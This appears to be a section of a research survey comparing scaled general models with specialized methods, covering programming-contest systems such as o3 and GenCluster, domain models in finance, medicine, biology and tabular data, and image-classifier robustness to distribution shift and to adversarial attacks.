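OpenAI's next model, o3, did better with much less help. El-Kishky and colleagues gave it the same six olympiad problems, without splitting them into subtasks or grouping the answers. They drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold.

o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. Many contest problems can be solved by trying every possibility, and a brute-force program that does this is easy to get right but too slow for the hidden tests. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a brute-force program alongside its fast one, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. In the published example, the inputs are random strings of one to four letters, each an "a" or a "b", and the script reports any disagreement between the two programs. OpenAI's engineers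 had built a related check into o1-ioi, which compared thousands of programs on generated inputs.

El-Kishky and colleagues write that such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning, without anyone designing them. This is likely because o3, like o1 before it, could run code while reasoning. If training rewards correct programs, attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes will earn more reward on average, so training will make that behavior more common. Human contestants have long tested their programs against brute-force solutions, so the technique was probably in o3's pretraining data. In that case, reinforcement learning only had to make o3 use it regularly.

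### Whether the ability was incidental

Unlike GPT-3's few-shot learning, o3's programming skill was not incidental, because OpenAI deliberately used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning models on tasks that included code. o3's habit of writing brute-force checkers is more plausibly incidental. As in Sutton's chess and speech examples, the hand-built and trained approaches aimed at the same task, and o3 made the hand-built selection procedure unnecessary.

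The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is also poorly controlled. o3 was trained with much more reinforcement learning, and El-Kishky and colleagues do not report how it would have scored with o1-ioi's selection procedure, which may still have added points.

Timing also weakens the comparison. o1-ioi had one attempt at problems nobody had seen, while OpenAI tested o3 after the contest. This was a later version of o3 than the one in the Codeforces test, with fresher training data. The team says that data ended before the olympiad, and a search of it did not find the problems. Still, researchers who test after a contest can try several models or selection rules and report the best result, which a live contest does not allow.

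Live contests in 2025 removed most of this doubt. OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI with a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none trained for the event, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It placed sixth against 330 human contestants. A month later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini solved 10. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". A harness is the software that developers build around a model. OpenAI still had to choose among candidate answers, but an experimental reasoning model now made the choice.

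Trained reasoning also helps where the hand-built filter cannot work. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 realistic software projects, has no public tests to filter with, and o1 beat GPT-4o on it by about 13 percentage points on the first attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software, an early version of o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points without any special test-time strategy. Li and colleagues introduced AlphaCode as a step toward tools that make programmers more productive, and these results are closer to that goal than a contest ranking is.

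### Hand-built selection returns

Developers with weaker models kept building selection procedures and got large gains from them. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, generates 5,000 programs per subtask and groups them by their outputs, much as o1-ioi did. It then runs a tournament in which the model takes the program with the longest reasoning from each group and compares it with those from ten randomly chosen other groups. The submissions come from the groups with the most wins.

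The NVIDIA team compared several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same programs for the 2025 IOI, where a gold medal required 438.3 points:

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's rule of favoring large groups did no better than chance here. Samadi and colleagues explain that models rarely find correct programs for problems this hard, so a group's size is a poor guide. Choosing the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule OpenAI used for o3, did worse than chance. o3's success therefore probably owed more to the quality of its programs than to this simple rule.

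GenCluster needed about 14.6 billion tokens for the six problems, half of them for the tournament. OpenAI's general-purpose system scored 533.29 on the same problems, though OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation the system used.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) specialized the model as well as the selection in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They collected 22,000 contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, write out reasoning and solutions. They then trained two NVIDIA models on the results, and also gave the smaller one some reinforcement learning.

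Their test-time strategy, GenCorrect, learns from the scores of its earlier submissions. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system picks ten that differ from each other. If $C$ is the set of programs it has picked as group centers so far, the next center is

$$c_{\text{next}} \in \arg\max_{c \notin C}\; \min_{z \in C}\,\bigl[1 - \text{sim}(c, z)\bigr]$$

where $\text{sim}(c, z)$ measures how much the code of two programs overlaps. The rule finds each remaining program's closest match in $C$ and picks the program whose closest match is least similar to it. Every other program joins the center it most resembles, and the system submits one program per group. The model then sees the subtask scores and a few of the best programs before it writes the next 200. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the olympiad's limit of 50.

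The next table shows scores on the 2025 IOI problems. The single-attempt scores all come from tests by Ficek and colleagues, who reported most of them as percentages of 600 points. The final figure for gpt-oss-120b is GenCluster's.

| Model | Single attempt | Single attempt after contest training | With test-time strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (NVIDIA) | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (NVIDIA) | 273 | 304 | 502 |
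| gpt-oss-120b | 244 | – | 447 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 332 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 341 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 396 | – | – |

None of these models reached the gold threshold in a single attempt. GLM-5.2, a general model from China, scored 92 points more than the larger NVIDIA model after its contest training. Both NVIDIA models also scored below DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose solutions they were trained on. Much of the apparent specialization here was a transfer of ability from a stronger general model. Ficek and colleagues kept the 2025 problems out of their own training data, but general models released in 2026 may have trained on them, so their single-attempt scores could be somewhat inflated.

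The 2026 olympiad in Tashkent was a cleaner test, because the NVIDIA team ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public. The team had retrained the larger model on solutions from GLM-5.2 and expanded the last round to 1,000 programs, with a selection step based on GenCluster. The system used up to 760 GPUs and scored 535.4. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it.

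The changes made for this contest may have mattered little. In five runs after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, with scores between 495.0 and 545.8. The live score was about 14 points above that average, well within the normal variation between runs.

### A temporary lead

A test-time strategy lets a weaker model get results that a stronger model later gets with less help. AlphaCode reached a rating of 1238 by sampling huge numbers of programs. Two and a half years later, o1-preview reached 1258 without a hand-built selection procedure, though the ratings come from different contests and are only roughly comparable. The full o1-ioi system stayed ahead of OpenAI's unaided models for only a few months. GenCluster added about 200 points to gpt-oss-120b's single-attempt score, and within a year GLM-5.2's single-attempt score was higher than gpt-oss-120b's by three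 quarters of that amount.

But stronger models can benefit from these strategies too. Between the first and fifth rounds of GenCorrect, the smaller NVIDIA model gained 108 points and the larger one, which had started slightly behind, gained 158. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the larger model makes better use of the feedback.

OpenAI went back to a modest harness for the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, where 12 of the world's best competitive programmers took part. A year earlier, its models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). This time its system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation, according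 to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). He said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

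## Specialized models in finance, medicine, biology and tabular data

Several companies and laboratories have trained models for a single field, expecting them to beat general models on that field's tasks. In finance and medicine, general models soon matched or beat the specialized ones on most public tests. The leading tools for protein structures and for predictions from tabular data are still specialized.

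### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, İrsoy and colleagues described a 50-billion-parameter language model that the financial data company Bloomberg had trained from scratch. They had concluded from earlier specialized models that general models could not replace specialized ones. Just over half of the training data, 363 billion tokens, was financial text, and the rest was general. Most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from web pages, and only 5 billion tokens came from Bloomberg's own news and analysis. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a rival project, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million.

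BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tasks, compared with 54.4 for the best of three general models of the time. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the same tasks. The last row of the table gives accuracy in percent, and the other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

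| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Conversations about earnings reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, with the same number of examples in its prompt. But Xianzhi Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and some of the tests differed. Their headline data had six categories where Bloomberg's had nine, and they made their own test split for company sentiment. In the earnings conversations, the difference favored BloombergGPT, which was given the correct answers to earlier questions, while GPT-4 had to rely on its own earlier answers.

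We also can't tell from the comparison whether financial training was useless. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, and Xianzhi Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 performed better because it was larger. A fair test of specialization would compare two models of the same size, one trained with the financial text and one without.

The published comparisons with GPT-4 also cover only public benchmarks, not Bloomberg's internal tests, which Wu and colleagues considered closest to the company's real needs. On the internal sentiment tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the next best model tested averaged 35.8. GPT-4 might well have outperformed BloombergGPT on these too.

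Small models trained on labeled examples of a single task beat both large models at classifying headlines and finding names. The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than transformers. It scored 82.7 when trained on similar agreements, but only 17.2 when trained on general text.

### Prompting against medical training

Google's Med-PaLM 2 is a version of its general PaLM 2 model, fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five examples in its prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised this to 90.2% without changing the model's parameters. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

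1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning on questions from a separate training set, and Medprompt discards the ones it gets wrong.
2. For each test question, Medprompt finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

None of these steps is specific to medicine. Medprompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on the medical tests and by 7.3 on exams in other fields, including law, accounting and nursing. GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples in its prompt used its own reasoning, compared with 83.8% when they used reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. To avoid tuning the prompts to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than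 on the rest. This doesn't rule out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some of the questions.

The result shows that a prompted general model could beat the best medical model of 2023, but not that medical training had no value, because the underlying models differed and GPT-4 scored below Med-PaLM 2 when given simpler prompts. Nori and colleagues did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2 or tune GPT-4 on medicine, and they thought tuning and prompting might work well together. Medprompt also used labeled exam questions from the benchmark's training set, which is a mild form of specialization.

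A year later, reasoning learned in training had replaced most of Medprompt's hand-built procedure, as it had in programming contests. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview the same questions with a plain prompt, and it scored 96.0%. Adding five examples now lowered its accuracy, although voting among several answers still helped. To check for memorization, they used 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, held after o1-preview's training data ended. The model scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

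*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were made from, which is a cleaner test of medical training. In the closely related *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the two versions showed no statistically significant difference in 68.5% of comparisons without examples and 74.2% with three examples. One likely reason is that the general models' training data already included a lot of medical text.

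More recent evidence is mixed. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test designed to avoid contamination, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. But *Medmarks* (2026), which compares six recent medical models with general counterparts, finds that medical training can be quite useful. On its open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 and the general model Qwen3 scored 0.516.

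The choice of questions may even determine which system ranks first. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American physicians who did not know which system had written each answer preferred OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from OpenEvidence users. An earlier study that used questions from ChatGPT users found that general models did better.

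### Science models: three results that seem to conflict

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results, such as spectra, microscope images and gels, from chemistry, biology and materials science. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialist 29.0%.

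All four specialized models are Intern models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the averages compare one developer's models with the rest of the industry's. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialization from differences in size and training. The result is still useful to a chemist choosing a model, but it provides little evidence about whether science training helps.

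*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the technical report for one of these four low-scoring models, compares the trillion-parameter model with Biology-Instruction, a smaller model specialized in DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both were trained on the same underlying biological data, although the Intern team had rewritten it in more fluent language. Intern-S1-Pro did better overall, averaging 52.5 over 21 tasks to the specialist's 39.2. The gap shrinks from 13 points to 10 without one task, predicting how brightly a protein glows, on which Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 and the specialist 2.6. The specialist won four tasks, including identifying families of RNA, which it won by a large margin.

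On the same tests, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. The larger model made better use of the specialized data, but general models without that data scored much lower than the small specialist. Intern-S1-Pro's developers had trained it for these tasks, so its skill at them was not incidental.

In neuroscience, a specialized model beat a much larger, leading general model. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, started from Qwen3-14B, a general model with 14 billion parameters. They extracted facts from a standard textbook and linked them in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "the substantia nigra produces dopamine". They then generated multiple-choice questions from the graph and trained the model on those that required one fact or a chain of two. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers,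 with extra reward for reasoning that mentioned the facts in the chain.

The test questions required chains of three to five facts:

| Model | Three facts (%) | Four facts (%) | Five facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before neuroscience training | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, after neuroscience training | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The specialist had never trained on chains this long, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But the test and training questions came from the same graph, so it had trained on the material being tested, including any errors introduced by the extraction. Gemini had not been trained on that graph. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that the same training would probably improve a larger model too, and that they did not test open-ended questions or knowledge from outside the graph.

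### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won an international prediction contest in 2020, predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence. It first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the other.

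A neural network then refines two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of the relations between every pair of positions. It updates each pair using triangles of positions, which builds in the geometric rule that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final module places each amino acid in space, and the system feeds its result back through the network several times. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades. At the 2020 contest, its median error was about 1 angstrom, less than the width of an atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8 angstroms.

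AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped much of this built-in geometry. It starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise, as image generators do with pixels. This change fits the trend Sutton described, but the model still trains only on molecular structures.

General language models have not overtaken AlphaFold. They score poorly on Biology-Instruction even though it tests simpler properties of sequences, while predicting a structure requires precise coordinates for thousands of atoms. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, so newer models may do better on such tests. A language model that can use software can run AlphaFold and interpret the output, but the prediction still comes from AlphaFold.

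### TabPFN

Much of the world's data is stored in tables, such as one with a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis. The usual way to predict a missing diagnosis is to fit a new model to each table, most often an ensemble of decision trees. TabPFN, which researchers in Freiburg introduced in 2022, is a transformer that takes the labeled rows and a new row as input and predicts the new row's label in a single pass. It builds directly on meta-learning, since its developers trained it on millions of small prediction tasks.

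All of these tasks were artificial. To create one, the developers' program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates rows of numbers from it, and picks one column to predict. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average error

$$\mathbb{E}_{(D,\,x,\,y)}\left[-\ln q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the labeled part of an artificial table, $x$ is a new row, $y$ is its true label, and $q_\theta$ is the probability TabPFN gives to that label. The lowest possible error belongs to the Bayesian prediction, which considers every process $\phi$ that could have generated the table and weights it by how well it explains the labeled rows:

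$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

Computing this integral directly is infeasible, but the network learns to approximate it. The built-in human knowledge is in the generator, which determines what kinds of tables the model is suited to. The 2025 version handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In its developers' tests on classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning.

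Language models can also make such predictions if someone writes each row as a sentence. TabLLM, a 2023 method that does this, helped most when there were very few labeled rows, because column names such as "blood pressure" let the model use what it had learned from text. With more rows, decision trees caught up. By 2026, language models could write and run the code to fit the trees or call TabPFN themselves. It is less clear how well the newest models would predict directly from thousands of rows of numbers without column names. GPT-4's success with earnings reports is not evidence of this ability, because those questions require finding figures in a table and doing arithmetic, not learning a statistical pattern.

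### When specialists kept their lead

Specialized models lost most clearly where the skill can be learned from ordinary text. The web is full of financial news and medical explanations, so BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 were trained in skills that larger general models would learn anyway. By contrast, few web pages explain how a change in a DNA sequence affects a gene's activity. The neuroscience model falls in between, since a general model learns much of the subject but not one textbook's exact contents.

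The form of the data also matters. According to *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), medical models often beat general ones on the kinds of image they were trained on, but generalized poorly to rare kinds. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for measurements over time, such as brain signals and animal calls. On one set of tasks using such data, it beat several small general models, often by a wide margin.

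Even on text tasks, general models do not always beat specialized ones. Wu and colleagues point out that the right way to mark names in a document depends on conventions, such as whether to mark "Mr. Musk" or only "Musk", and whether Twitter counts as a company or a product. A specialized model learns these conventions from labeled examples. General models have remained weaker at least in medicine, where *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that they were much less accurate than task-specific models at matching terms to entries in standard medical vocabularies.

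Finally, a specialized model lasts longer if its developers can rebuild it on a better general model. Bloomberg had trained its model from scratch, so keeping up with GPT-4 would have meant paying for another full training run. Stephen and Jha could use their questions to train whichever open model is strongest next year. Their base model scored 78.1% on average before the neuroscience training, which added 11.4 points.

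These patterns come from a few cases that differ in several ways at once. AlphaFold, for example, has unusual data, an unusual output and a custom design, so we can't tell from its success which of these matters most.

### The argument for specialization

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialized systems will keep outperforming general ones because resources are limited. A system that devotes all its capacity to one task should do better at it than a system that also handles unrelated tasks. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, and negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another. They doubt that a single AI could match two specialists at predicting protein structures and folding laundry unless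 it contained specialized parts.

They accept the bitter lesson, but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. As computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still benefit from specializing in proteins. The change from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 fits this distinction well.

The paper's best-known critics, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, object to a different claim, that human intelligence is not general. Hassabis argues that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Neither position settles whether to build a specialized model for proteins, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold.

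The Intern-S1-Pro team challenges this view more directly, arguing that a large enough general model, trained jointly on general and specialized tasks, can beat a specialized model even in its niche. Their biology results are an example. They encountered the conflicts that Goldfeder and colleagues describe, and reduced them partly by putting different instructions before scientific and general training data. The no free lunch theorem can't settle the matter, because it covers all possible problems, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. Whether joint training helps or hurts has to be tested for each task.

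*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes that in medicine, a general language model should work with a group of specialist models, with a clinician making the final decision. The system matched or outperformed large medical models at tasks such as judging disease severity, and cost much less to develop. Its developers can add a new specialist without retraining the general model.

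## Image recognition under changed conditions and under attack

Image classifiers that do well on their test photographs often fail on slightly different ones. Two research programs have tried to fix this, both under the name "robustness". One studied natural distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, such as new camera angles or a different source of photographs. The other studied adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Training on larger and more varied data helped greatly with natural distribution shift but much less with adversarial examples.

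### Robustness beyond accuracy

Most work on natural shift started from ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers later collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, in the same way as the original. Every classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on the new test set than on the original, while people did about equally well on both.

Many papers then reported techniques that raised accuracy on shifted images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, pointed out that a technique can do this simply by making the classifier better at everything. They proposed to measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

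$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with 80% on the standard test typically get 68% on the shifted one, A's effective robustness is +7 points. If those with 90% typically get 80%, B's is −4 points, even though B is slightly more accurate than A on the shifted images.

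Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from 78 ordinary ImageNet models, and the fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2. They tested 204 models in total, including 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to artificial changes such as added noise or blur often did not carry over to natural ones.

Adversarially trained models were a partial exception. They averaged 5 to 7 points of effective robustness on consecutive video frames that look alike to people. But their overall accuracy was so much lower that, on the hardest frames, they were still less accurate than the same network without adversarial training, by 8.5 points on one video dataset and 0.7 on the other.

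Training on more varied data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. The best of the highly accurate models gained 1 to 2 points on newly collected photographs. One of these had trained on a billion Instagram images, but another model, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing. Taori and colleagues concluded that larger datasets had diminishing returns and that progress would probably require new algorithmic ideas.

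### CLIP and its training data

A much larger gain came within a year from OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web so that each image's embedding would be close to its caption's. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a lion" and picks the closest.

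OpenAI compared CLIP with a standard network that matched its 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and the standard network 64.3%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, the scores were 72.3% and 32.6%. CLIP used no ImageNet labels and no technique from the robustness program. OpenAI wanted CLIP to take on many visual tasks, so the model's robustness was largely incidental.

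CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including the amount and source of its training data, its use of captions and its training objective. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences, partly by training in CLIP's way on a version of ImageNet with captions. The captions, the objective and the size of the training set made little or no difference to robustness. Changing the source of the images from ImageNet to YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photos, made a substantial difference. They concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because of the images it had trained on, and that captions had helped only by making such a dataset easy to assemble.

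*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. But if Fang and colleagues are right, "scale" describes the cause only loosely. OpenAI needed a huge dataset to get that much variety, but the same number of images from a narrow source would not have made CLIP as robust.

CLIP's web-scale training data contains sketches, odd angles and bad lighting, so the "shifted" test images may resemble images it was trained on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing web images that resembled the test images more closely than any ImageNet image did. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy, and under shift they still did far better than models trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the standard test. Near-copies of the test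 images therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage under shift.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a 2024 paper with the same lead researcher, found a different result when it filtered the web data by whole styles of image. A CLIP model trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles had come from seeing those styles in training.

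This hardly matters for a classifier meant to work on users' photographs, where scale has overtaken the targeted techniques, but it matters more for conditions that nobody has photographed yet. CLIP's scores are weak evidence of how it would perform under those conditions, because the old tests no longer measure how a model handles something new to it.

### Adversarial attacks and adversarial training

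An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the usual form of the attack, an attacker may change each number by at most 8. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each number would increase the classifier's error, shifts all the numbers slightly in those directions, and repeats. The altered image usually looks the same to a person. One ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 0% under attack.

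The main defense is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout its training. Its goal is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker takes an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the error $L$ of the network $f_\theta$ as large as possible, without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. In the outer part, the defender looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst-case error low on average over the data $D$. In practice, each training step runs a short attack on the current network and then trains the network on the altered images. With a ten-step attack, this takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

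Researchers score defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. The true figure could be lower, since someone may invent a better attack.

### Slow progress on CIFAR-10

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that additional compute helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

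Much of the later progress came from larger networks and from artificial images produced by image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks to find the best balance between the two, and reached 73.7%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) switched from convolutional networks to a transformer. Their basic version scored 71.3%, and a larger one trained with five times as many passes through the data scored 75.0%. In a separate test with a weaker attack, the transformer scored 57% when trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images and 74% when nine tenths of the training images were artificial.

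MeanSparse, a method that adjusts an adversarially trained network after training, has the highest score on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its score as 75.3%.

| Year | System | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Early adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2023 | Best on the leaderboard | 93.3 | 71.1 |
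| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| 2025 | Juntao Wu and colleagues | 95.8 | 75.0 |

In July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. This could mean that progress has stopped or that researchers have stopped submitting models. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since the leaderboard's best ImageNet model has a robust accuracy of 62%, while AdvXL, a 2024 system, reached 71% against changes of the same size. AdvXL uses adversarial training on a much larger scale, with about a billion parameters and 5 billion training examples, so in this case scale improved the specialized method without replacing it.

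Robust models also remain less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Developers of general models therefore have a reason not to use adversarial training by default.

### How far the best models are from people

To estimate how far scaling could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their results. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, it would take the form

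$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, which no amount of compute would exceed.

To compare the network with people, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that their best network had misclassified. Assuming that people would label all the others correctly, average human accuracy was 90.5%, about 17 points above the network's 73.7%. The attack had made some images impossible to label correctly, including one of a horse that people no longer recognized as a horse. Without the 727 images that the team judged invalid, the network scored 79.5% and people 96.5%, so the gap barely changed.

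These human figures are rough because they come from three colleagues on the project. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so the study doesn't show how people would do on images optimized to fool their own brains.

According to the scaling law, current methods would need about $10^{30}$ operations to reach human performance on this task, which involves only ten categories of thumbnail-sized pictures. The team's best network had used a little over $10^{21}$. If compute for the task grew fivefold a year, as it has for the largest AI models, reaching $10^{30}$ would take about 13 years. The estimate extrapolates a long way from small networks, and a better algorithm could make it irrelevant.

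### Why broad data does not stop an attacker

The two problems differ in how the test images are chosen. Under natural shift, images are collected without regard to the model's weaknesses. Adding new kinds of photographs to the training data makes more of these images resemble ones the model has trained on, so average accuracy rises. An attacker searches for the worst image within the allowed changes. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 17 values, the picture has up to about $10^{3780}$ altered versions, too many for any dataset to include. The attacker needs only one that the model gets wrong.

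*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why an adversarial image almost always lies close to an ordinary one. It examines the set of all images that a network confidently places in a category such as "cat", including images that look like noise to people. Photographs of real cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the "cat" set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions.

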